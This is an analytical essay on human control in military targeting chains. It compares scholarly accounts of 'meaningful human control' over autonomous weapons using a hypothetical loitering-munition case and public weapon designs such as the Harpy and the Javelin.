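# Human control in the decision chain of military weapons, and whether it can be removed

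## The steps from finding a target to firing, and where people stand in them

Armed forces attack a target through a series of steps that soldiers call the targeting chain or kill chain. Someone sets an aim, a person or sensor finds a possible target and identifies it, a commander weighs whether to attack it, a crew launches a weapon, and the force then checks what the weapon hit. Machines now do part of the work at nearly every step, and some weapons carry out the last steps on their own. A human may well always remain somewhere in the chain, as people often say in response to worries about automation, but the value of that reassurance depends on which step the person occupies and what they can know and do there.

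### From the aim to the assessment

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the alliance's manual for planning attacks, divides the work of a headquarters into six phases, from the commander's intent to the assessment of results. Units nearer the fighting can use a quicker sequence inside that cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. The US targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), uses nearly the same names. To show where people stand, this section divides the chain a little differently, into nine steps: aim, search, identification, selection, legal and collateral-damage check, approval, launch, terminal guidance and assessment.

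People set the aim of an attack. In NATO, the member states approve broad sets of targets, and the commander of the operation decides what attacks on them should achieve. Drones, satellites, radars and intelligence analysts then look for targets that fit, and staff add what they find to a list of candidates. Software does a growing share of this work. Decision-support systems propose or rank targets for people to approve, but do not fire weapons themselves. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report on internal documents, says that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

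Identification means establishing what an object is. NATO asks for reasonable certainty that an object with a certain function, at a certain place, is a valid military objective. It accepts many kinds of evidence, including visual observation by a person, electronic signatures, friend-or-foe systems and biometric data. Several of these need no human observer. Selection is the separate act of choosing which identified object to attack. When the staff know of targets in advance, a board under the commander, including operations, intelligence and legal officers, validates each one. The commander then approves a prioritised list, which counts as a formal order to attack. A weapon that carries its own sensor and a stored description of its targets can both identify and select them in flight.

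Before an attack there should also be a legal and collateral-damage check. Legal advisers review the targets, though the commander remains responsible. Certified analysts estimate the likely harm to civilians by modelling the type of weapon, the time of the attack and what stands nearby. NATO uses the American method and insists that the estimate should aid the commander's judgement, not replace it. Whoever holds "target engagement authority" then decides whether to approve the attack. Commanders can delegate that authority, and for urgent targets NATO recommends delegating it to the lowest practical level where possible. The person who approves may therefore be a general with a full file on the target or a much more junior officer with a video feed.

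Launch is usually a human act, such as pressing a switch, although some defensive weapons can fire automatically once a crew has turned them on. Terminal guidance is the steering of the weapon over the last stretch of its path. An operator may guide the weapon by watching video or holding a laser on the target, or the weapon may use satellite navigation or its own seeker. NATO doesn't name this step separately but includes it in "engage", which suits a bomb heading for a fixed point better than a weapon that is still searching as it flies. In the assessment, analysts compare the result with what the commander wanted, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to attack again.

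Much of this process changes with the time available. The boards and lists are used mainly in deliberate targeting, which deals with known targets on a schedule. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. For the most urgent of these, NATO wants procedures that speed up the decision, and it acknowledges that commanders may have to accept more risk.

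Even an ordinary attack by a crewed aircraft divides the steps among many people. Ekelhof, who researches targeting practice, describes one in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners. An F-16 sets out on a night of cloud and heavy rain to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. Staff have already approved the compound as a target, checked the law and estimated the risk to civilians as low. The pilot flies to the zone from which the bomb can reach its target, typically never sees the compound, and presses the release when the bomb's computer suggests the moment. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point.

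Very little of the judgement behind an attack happens in the cockpit. Ekelhof argues that it happens earlier and elsewhere, and that control in modern targeting is "distributed" over many people and some machines. This supports the claim that humans remain in the chain, because people may have thought about the attack even if the person who fires has only a small role. It also makes the claim harder to prove, because whoever makes it has to be able to name the person, the step, and what that person judged.

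### What the law asks of an attacker

Later sections rely on three duties in the law of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out, and NATO doctrine includes all three. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive. NATO takes "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available at the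 time.

Allies interpret these duties differently. NATO's manual includes a presumption that an object normally in civilian use is civilian when its status is in doubt. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law has no such presumption and that the realities of combat do not allow the certainty it might require.

The duties apply at different steps. Distinction applies mostly at identification. Proportionality applies at approval, when the commander has to weigh the military gain against civilian lives. The duty to cancel continues after approval for as long as cancelling is feasible, so it matters whether anyone can still see the target and stop the weapon. If nobody can recall the weapon, all the checking has to happen before launch, using information that gets older with every minute of flight.

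### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers use the term "loop" to describe a person's position relative to a weapon. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself but a person can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop attacks once the weapon is active. The terms refer to what specialists call the critical functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. These functions are central to the talks on autonomous weapons that states have held since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists two papers from the chair about them that year.

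An autonomous weapon performs the critical functions itself. Under the US Department of Defense's definition, it can choose and attack targets alone once an operator has switched it on. The definition also covers systems that an operator can override, so an autonomous weapon can have a human on the loop. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this definition the standard view and find it too broad for most purposes, since it includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar emissions, and landmines, some of them decades old. The term is still disputed, as Tan noted in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), although states in Geneva agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026. AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that countries are already using weapons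 that can select targets and apply force without human intervention.

The loop terms describe a person's relation to one function of a weapon, but a weapon has several. Lundgren and Wood point out that it is much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a human has already identified than for a machine to find the target and then hand the tracking to a human. Both arrangements have a "human in the loop" somewhere, so the phrase means little unless the function is specified.

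### The claim and its official form

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) contains an official version of the claim. The Board is a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its reports do not necessarily represent the Pentagon's position. Its task force thought the American military was using too little autonomy, partly because the word made some commanders imagine computers acting without control. To correct this impression, it stated that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", and that no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

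The Board's first reason was that a program is limited by its information, computing time and algorithms, so its designers determine how independent it can be. Its second was that every such machine works with people, who plan its mission, watch it and take over parts of the task. Both points are fair. The Board was writing about unmanned vehicles in general, for which autonomy often meant landing or following a route.

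The Board's statement is a weak assurance about weapons, though. A soldier on patrol acts under orders, rules and training that other people devised, but may also pick out a person and shoot without asking anyone. If that soldier is not fully autonomous, a weapon can also fall short of full autonomy and still select and attack targets alone. Lundgren and Wood separate two senses of autonomy. In philosophy and law, the word suggests a free agent who makes genuine choices. In engineering, it means carrying out a task without someone directly overseeing it. No present weapon is autonomous in the philosophical sense. The dispute over weapons concerns the engineering sense, and the Board's denial does not resolve it.

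Similar language is still in use. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill so that humans retain authority over lethal force. An officer can have responsibility without authority, because a court or a superior can hold the officer responsible for an attack that the officer had no means of stopping.

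People who say that a human is always in the chain may mean several things. The weakest meaning is *presence*: some person designed, ordered or activated the weapon. This claim is nearly impossible to refute, because people build and deploy weapons. *Approval* means that a person agreed to this particular attack. *Veto* means that a person could still have stopped it in the time available. A person can have either of these without the other. A gunner who fires a fire-and-forget missile, which needs no guidance from its operator after launch, approves a shot at one tank but cannot then take it back. The supervisor of an automatic defence system may approve no individual shot but be able to halt them all.

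The strongest reading of human control is *informed judgement*, which means that the person had the information, time and authority to judge the attack and change it. A person can approve an attack without such judgement. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that worry from a hearing in Washington in September 2026. If software proposes targets faster than people can check them, people may approve every attack with hardly any judgement.

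### One strike, four readings

In a hypothetical case, a brigade wants to keep enemy armour away from a river crossing. Its commander orders a search of a square of farmland ten kilometres on each side. A crew loads images of tracked vehicles into a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and dives onto a target. They enter the edges of the square and a limit of forty-five minutes, then launch it. After ten minutes, jamming cuts the radio link, and the munition goes on searching, as its makers intended. In the thirty-eighth minute, its camera picks up a bulldozer beside a barn, where a farmer is using it to dig a shelter for his family. The software matches the bulldozer's shape to its images of tracked vehicles, and the munition dives.

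Engineers wrote the matching software, a commander ordered the search and a crew pressed the launch switch, so people were present at several steps of this strike. But nobody approved attacking the bulldozer or knew it was there. Nobody had a veto, because the link was down for twenty-eight minutes. Nor did anyone exercise informed judgement about the attack, even further up the chain, where Ekelhof recommends looking. The legal adviser and the commander had considered a type of vehicle in an area, but not this bulldozer, this barn or the people beside it.

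A defender of the claim could reply that the crew approved the attack by launching, which is sometimes a reasonable view. If the square had been a hundred metres wide, with a column of tanks in plain view and a limit of one minute, launching would have been very close to approving an attack on those tanks. With a hundred square kilometres to search and a limit of three quarters of an hour, the crew approved a search for targets that matched a description. The two cases differ by degree, and much of the argument about "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that human involvement must be substantial, is about where along that scale the involvement stops being substantial.

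Small changes to the story make the other readings true one at a time. If the link holds and the operator has an abort button, she has a veto, provided that the dive lasts long enough for her to notice the mistake and react. She still has not approved the attack, because it goes ahead if she does nothing. If the munition cannot dive until she presses "confirm", the attack requires her approval. But if the prompt shows a blurred thumbnail and expires after four seconds, she cannot make an informed judgement, because she cannot recognise what she is agreeing to destroy. With a sharp picture, a minute to study it and the authority to refuse, she can. Even then, she might mistake the bulldozer for a tank, so whether control prevents error is a separate question.

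The engineers, the commander and the crew are present in every version of the attack, from one that nobody controls to one that the operator fully controls, so their presence doesn't show how much control anyone had. To determine that, an investigator would need to know what was on the operator's screen, how many seconds she took to answer the prompt, whether the link was working, and what would have happened to her if she had said no.

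## What "meaningful human control" means

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the standard that sets how much a person must know, and be able to do, for their part in an attack to count as control. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase in a 2013 commentary on UK policy, which called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 takes its name from the provision of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons, and it helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

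People often use the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying what is being controlled, so its meaning varies. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the phrase could refer to control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over attacks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) took it to mean control over selecting and engaging targets. These are different kinds of control, since an officer can have thorough control over a weapon's settings but very little over what it hits.

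A hypothetical case makes the main accounts easier to compare. A drone films armoured vehicles along a tree line. Forty minutes later, a crew launches a loitering munition to search a square of farmland five kilometres on each side. For twenty minutes, it will dive onto anything that matches a tracked armoured vehicle. The square contains a hamlet and several farms. After launch, nobody can call the munition back or see through its camera. Its makers have warned that it tells tanks from cars well but often confuses tanks with bulldozers.

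### Two checklists

In *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), written by its managing partner Richard Moyes, Article 36 starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Something more than approval is therefore necessary, and Moyes proposes four elements:

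- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that users can understand how it works and it fails safely if it fails.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person judges and acts while that information is still good, and can intervene in time if the weapon operates for long.
- Accountability covers the commander and also the organisations that produce the weapon and the information.

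All four come in degrees. Moyes argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer search always means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's own aims may change. A wide stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small patch of land. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper by Roff and Moyes, adds that "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another machine might be the one to intervene.

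The munition does badly on information and timing. The crew's picture of the square is forty minutes old at launch and an hour old by the end of the search, and nobody can intervene. It is unclear whether that is bad enough to fail. Moyes discusses a very similar case, an attack on a group of fighting vehicles. If the group is in a confined area that the commander knows about, treating it as one attack may be reasonable. As the vehicles spread out, the commander understands less and less of the ground between them, until a legal judgement about the whole is no longer reasonable. Moyes doesn't say where that point is, and he thinks existing law doesn't specify it.

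Horowitz and Scharre (2015) wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They started from weapons already in use, and argued on the website Just Security that a definition that excludes many weapons used for decades without controversy must have missed what is new about autonomy. Their account has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control.

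None of these components requires that anyone can stop the weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre say that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though everything the pilot knows about it comes from sensors and computers. By this standard, the munition's crew could have control too, if they know enough about the square. They probably don't have it while there are working farms in the square, because the munition is known to mistake bulldozers for targets. If the farmers had left and taken their machinery, the crew probably would have control by this standard, but Moyes would still count the lack of an abort button against them.

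### Tracking and tracing

These lists don't explain why their items add up to control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws an explanation from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which requires that the mechanism producing the action respond to reasons and be the person's own. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help and know that going out is right, but stay inside because the mechanism doesn't respond to those reasons. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond the brain to include the machines and organisations through which people act.

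Their *tracking* condition corresponds to responding to reasons. A system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To define this response, they use two conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the proposition that children are present at the target, and let M be the method by which the attacker finds out. M tracks P if:

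1. were P true, M would indicate that children are present; and
2. were P false, M would not indicate it.

The system's behaviour must then change, since the presence of children is a reason to hold fire. Good test results do not prove that a system tracks such reasons. The paper describes an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Tracking does not have to be perfect, though, and the paper acknowledges that people will need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

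The *tracing* condition corresponds to ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be in control of events when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, responsibility for a munition's dive could trace back to its launch or design.

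On this account, oddly, a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still be used unlawfully. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it serves her reasons, bad as they are, and the attack traces back to her. A weapon can also fail to be under control even when its limits are understood and everyone involved means well. Its programmers may know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Then nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. This could easily happen with the munition if the warning about bulldozers never got beyond the training school.

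The munition fails the tracking test even if the commander has read the warning, because it would still dive if the vehicle below were a bulldozer, whose driver the commander has every reason to spare. On the paper's account, however, people can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. Planners could give automated cars that cope badly with cyclists a lane of their own. Using the munition over a square with no bulldozers in it would help in a similar way.

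Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks the tracking condition is too demanding. A thermostat cannot respond to the fact that today's visitor has a medical condition and will fall ill in a cold room, but the person who set it still controls the temperature and is at fault for forgetting the visitor. Someone who fires blindly into the air likewise controls the gun, but is grossly negligent. In Wood's view, people can exercise meaningful control entirely before launch, by limiting the area, the time, the payload and the description of the target. He too discusses an anti-tank weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers. A responsible user would keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines.

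The gun example doesn't fully support Wood's argument. The shooter controls the gun but not whom the bullet hits, and the people it might hit are the reason for having a standard. Wood describes control over a weapon, while Moyes asked about control over an attack. In practice the positions are closer than this suggests, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could also approve the munition for use over ground without bulldozers. But if the crew launched it over working farms and it killed a farmer, Wood would call this negligent control, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say the munition had not been under meaningful control.

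### Rules for different weapons, and control by an organisation

The accounts so far offer one test for every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, think that this is a mistake. They had earlier described the requirement as "little more than an empty box", in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), and they fill it by asking what a human controller is for. They find three functions. A person acts as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, provides someone whom a court can hold responsible, and ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions about life and death. How much control these functions need depends on the weapon and its use. The authors adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

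| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can abort |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks within the mission set at activation, with no further human part |

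If-then rules set the level for each case according to the weapon, where it is used and what it can do. The default is L1 or L2, and less human control requires an exception that states have agreed internationally. L4 might be acceptable for a system that only defends against objects such as incoming shells. L3 might be enough for a planned attack on a target that people have already approved, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is a reason for more human control.

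Amoroso and Tamburrini regard L5 as incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the choice of targets reliably traces back to a person. A salvo that a crew fires at one particular line of tanks still counts as L1, even if the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. A missile that searches a designated "kill box" for targets does not, although they call this a borderline case. The munition is at L5 and clearly fails, because it loiters over inhabited land looking for crewed vehicles that may have moved. To satisfy the default rule, its crew would need a working video link and would have to pick the target themselves.

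Ekelhof objects to looking for control at the moment of launch. In her ICRC post, she points out that one can argue either way about whether the F-16 pilot in her example exercises meaningful control. She thinks it is more useful to ask how the military organisation ensures control over its critical targeting decisions. People often approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use, so a test limited to the weapon and its operator would miss that approval. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* similarly argues that, after an imagined strike that kills six non-combatants, investigators should also ask about the designers and the planner who allowed the weapon into the area.

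This fits the F-16's attack on the compound, which planners had assessed in advance. Planning also provides much of the human control if the munition hits the tanks in the film. But if it hits a bulldozer that arrived later, no human chose that target, so there is no choice to distribute. Amoroso and Tamburrini make much the same criticism of the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which places control at the planning stage. It may work for known targets, but it helps little with targets that turn up during the search.

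Lawyers and philosophers also disagree about whether following procedure is enough for control. Mark Roorda holds that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures properly, even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. Peter Asaro wants a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can operate at a distance, but doubt that a procedure guarantees the understanding that tracing requires, since a commander may sign every form without knowing how the weapon behaves.

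### Changing the area, the time and the target

None of these authors discusses this exact munition, but their criteria give fairly definite results for different versions of the case. In the second column, the crew can see a line of tanks and nothing else in the search area. In the third, the land is inhabited.

| Account | 5 km square, 20 minutes | 200 m square, 1 minute | 50 km square, 6 hours |
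|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Doubtful: ageing information, no intervention | Yes | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Only if the crew know there are no lookalikes | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, while bulldozers may be present | Yes, if a responsible person understands the weapon | No |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No: L5 | Yes: in effect L1 | No |
| Ekelhof (ICRC) | Depends on what the planners assessed | Yes | Doubtful |
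| Wood | Yes, if the limits allow for the weapon's weakness | Yes | Very unlikely |

The extreme cases are easy to judge. The large search covers a hundred times as much ground as the original one, and by its end the drone footage is more than six and a half hours old. Even Wood, the most permissive of the group, says that responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time. The disagreement is over the middle case, which depends on whether good preparation can make up for having no veto.

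A more distinctive target helps with distinction but does very little for proportionality. If the munition homes in on military radar instead of the shape of a vehicle, it will not mistake a farmer's bulldozer for a target, because farmers do not own air-defence radars. But Amoroso and Tamburrini, discussing the Israeli Harpy, which loiters in search of radars, point out that an enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital. The weapon would identify the radar correctly but could still carry out a disproportionate attack, because it cannot weigh what is nearby.

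Human targets are harder to judge because whether someone is a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender often depends more on behaviour and context than on shape. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted in 2018 that machines could distinguish civilians who seemed to be taking part in armed resistance from other civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve each attack on people, even in a desert with no civilians, so that someone can check whether a target is wounded or surrendering. For the munition over farmland, they would require a person to choose the target.

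### Why control might be necessary at all

One argument starts from Additional Protocol I, which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 36 reads this phrase as referring to people. A machine programmed to attack certain heat patterns carries out a process and does not itself apply the law. A commander has to take that process into account when judging whether the attack is legal. The law requires this judgement for each attack, so a machine may not go on to another attack without a new judgement. Moyes fears that, with autonomous weapons, people will otherwise interpret "attack" so broadly that a single judgement covers a whole campaign.

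The argument doesn't depend on how well machines perform, so the claim that they may err less than soldiers does not rebut it. A better reply is that a commander who assesses the square and orders the launch has made the judgement the law requires. Wood adds that an "attack" in law can be a larger concerted effort rather than each individual strike, and Moyes accepts that one attack may hit several objects. So the legal argument establishes that a person must judge each attack, but it leaves open how large an attack can be, and the munition case depends on that. Horowitz and Scharre describe a related disagreement. Some people see meaningful human control as a way to ensure compliance with existing law, and others see it as a further principle that could forbid a weapon even if its use met every existing rule.

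The second group often appeals to dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, argues that even in war we must acknowledge the personhood of those we deal with, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with doing so. He says that when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die, and he finds this absence of human intention profoundly disrespectful. Susanne Burri replies that a machine following its algorithms is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Her critics answer that her view reduces killing to a check on whether the target is legitimate, and leaves out the value of the target's life.

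Burri's comparison leaves out the people who sent the machine, whereas a lion attacks without anyone sending it. Ordinary warfare poses a more awkward problem for the dignity argument. The F-16 pilot never sees the people in the compound, and an artillery crew may know only a grid reference. If respect requires someone to consider each person as an individual, much of accepted warfare fails to meet that requirement. If a general human intention to attack these enemies is enough, a carefully limited autonomous weapon might meet it too. The argument is most persuasive against a weapon that searches for people whom nobody has yet identified, and it barely applies to one that intercepts shells.

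Sparrow is also one of the philosophers associated with the "responsibility gap", the worry that an autonomous weapon may do something terrible for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how this could happen in criminal law. A weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had chosen it. The commander says the weapon's behaviour was unforeseeable. The programmers, manufacturers and officials who reviewed the weapon say their roles were limited, or that nobody could test for every battlefield. A conviction requires intent or knowledge, and the prosecutor may be unable to prove either against any of them.

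Burri answers that a conscientious commander uses such a weapon only where she can establish that the harm will be permissible, and that she is responsible if she uses it elsewhere. Johannes Himmelreich adds that a commander can control an outcome without being certain of it. She controls it if giving some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and not giving the order would prevent it. In this sense, the munition's commander controls whether a search takes place. But whether the search ends at a tank or a bulldozer may depend on differences she cannot see. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that her claim to control weakens as her understanding of the battlefield gets worse.

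This closes much of the gap, because she can be blamed for launching without an adequate picture. It does not cover cases in which she took every reasonable care and the weapon did something bizarre. A soldier who makes a reasonable mistake may not be a criminal either, so the absence of a culprit does not always indicate a gap. But if machines make more of the targeting choices, criminal law may govern less and less of what happens in war. Making states pay for all damage would compensate victims, but Amoroso and Tamburrini object that payment cannot condemn an individual's wrong as punishment does. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility could help, but favours prohibiting weapons with the human out of the loop.

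### Is it the right standard?

Critics have complained about the word "meaningful" from the start. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement", though he supports a refined version. Horowitz and Scharre feared it could become "an empty platitude" that only seems to settle the matter. Moyes replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone spelled out the control they require. UNIDIR points out that the law of war already relies on terms its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering".

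The phrase has some content. It excludes a person who presses a button without knowing why, and everyone in the table would accept the one-minute attack on visible tanks. But under a treaty that required only "meaningful human control", one state could field the munition and another could call it illegal, and both could cite serious scholars. That may be tolerable in a phrase meant to start a negotiation, but a rule that a crew must follow needs figures for area and time, or at least a way of arriving at them.

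A more practical objection is that human control defeats the purpose of autonomy. Armed forces most want autonomy where jamming cuts the link to the operator or an attack comes too fast for people to respond. Wood calls some versions of the standard "bans in disguise", because requiring direct control over every individual attack would rule out missile defences that few people object to. He is right about a requirement that strict. But Roff, in an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, says that Moyes's earliest arguments did not entail physical control over the weapon, and Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception for defensive systems. Their rules would still ground the munition whenever jamming cut its link. This is a real military disadvantage, and those who want the rule should acknowledge that they are asking armies to accept it.

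Others would replace "control" with "judgement" or use both words. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Wood reports that the UN expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. Judgement is what the button-presser lacks, but it isn't enough alone, because a person can judge that an attack is wrong and have no means of stopping it. Article 36 treats control as the means of acting on judgement, and the UN group's longer phrase includes both.

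By 2026 the debate also had a third term, "meaningful human command". It shifts attention from the operator to the officer who sets the aim and limits and answers for the result. That suits Ekelhof's description of how armed forces work, and it fits weapons that lose contact after launch, since an order can remain in force after the radio link is lost. It also gives the officer a lot to assess. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it will be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

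Command over soldiers also works partly because soldiers can make up for what the commander does not know. A lieutenant sent to destroy tanks in a square can see that one of the vehicles is a bulldozer, hold fire and report back. A munition can do this only if its makers have equipped it to recognise a bulldozer and given it a communications link for reporting back.

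## What weapon designs show: drones, anti-armour missiles and sentry guns

A weapon's design determines what its crew can see and whether they can call it back. Technical descriptions can therefore help identify the last human decision in an attack, meaning the last moment when a person can affect what the weapon hits. That moment can differ greatly between two missiles built to destroy the same tank, and between two settings of one missile.

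After that moment, software takes over. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explain how weapons recognise targets. A program compares a sensor's readings with a library of stored signatures, a principle that dates from the 1970s. The signatures are simple: shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, sound for a submarine. The method works well in good weather against a plain background, but false detections rise sharply in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. The program ignores anything that doesn't match, which is a crude form of distinction, but it cannot judge whether a tank's crew are trying to surrender or whether civilians are nearby.

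In 2017, developers of this software still used machine learning only in experiments, because they could not predict how a trained program would react to unfamiliar scenes. Companies have since put trained image recognition into small drones and gun turrets.

### Drones

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, has a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, who may be thousands of kilometres away and watch its video over a satellite link. To attack with a laser-guided Hellfire missile, the crew point a laser at the target and the missile steers towards the reflected light. The last human decision comes after launch, because the operator can still divert the missile by moving the laser onto empty ground. A missile that averages 300 metres per second and starts six kilometres away takes about 20 seconds to arrive, and in the last few seconds it can no longer turn far enough to avoid the target.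 The crew therefore approve the attack and keep a veto for most of the flight. Whether they also exercise informed judgement depends on how clear the video is and what they know about the people in it.

Many small attack drones now have target lock. The pilot flies the drone by video and marks an object on the screen, and software then steers the drone into it. This is useful because jamming often cuts the link during the final approach, as Ukrainian and Russian pilots have found. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, the attack continues for 20 seconds with nobody able to stop it. The Reaper's crew had about the same amount of time in which they could still intervene.

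The pilot of the small drone chooses the target, and the software only has to follow that patch of the image, although it may lose the patch behind smoke or trees and pick up something similar nearby. Lundgren and Wood found this arrangement, in which a person finds the target and the machine tracks it, less troubling. The pilot has approved the attack and can call it off while the link to the drone is working.

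Israel's Harpy finds its own targets. Israel developed it by drawing on its very successful use of decoy drones and radar-homing missiles against air defences in Lebanon in 1982. The munition flies to a preset area, turns on a seeker that detects radar emissions, and dives onto the source. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the original Harpy as operating in complete autonomy. Its crew approve an attack on a type of radar in a certain area, but not on the particular radar it hits. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours, and its operators can program it before launch to attack secondary targets if it doesn't find the ones they most want to hit. In its autonomous mode, the last human decision may come nine hours before impact, and an enemy can drive a truck-mounted radar into a town in much less time.

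The Harop, an upgrade of the Harpy, also has a mode in which an operator supervises the attack. The munition searches with optical and infrared sensors, and the operator can abort until a few seconds before impact, then send it back to loitering or order it to destroy itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that armed forces seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and to prefer the supervised mode for targets such as armoured vehicles. Knowing that a Harop was used is therefore not enough to determine whether an operator could have stopped the attack.

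The United States, Germany and Britain all began work on loitering munitions that could attack without an operator, but none of the projects got beyond research and development. Cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting all contributed to this. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it couldn't control at all times. Israel, however, built one and exported it widely, so whether a human stays in the decision chain for these weapons depends on each government's policy.

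### Anti-armour missiles and shells

The gunner of a Javelin, an American shoulder-fired missile, looks at a vehicle through a thermal sight, adjusts a set of brackets around its image, waits for the missile's seeker to lock on, and fires. The missile then compares each new image with the earlier ones and steers itself, usually climbing first to hit the thin armour on the roof. The gunner's last decision is to fire at one particular vehicle, which the gunner has just been looking at.

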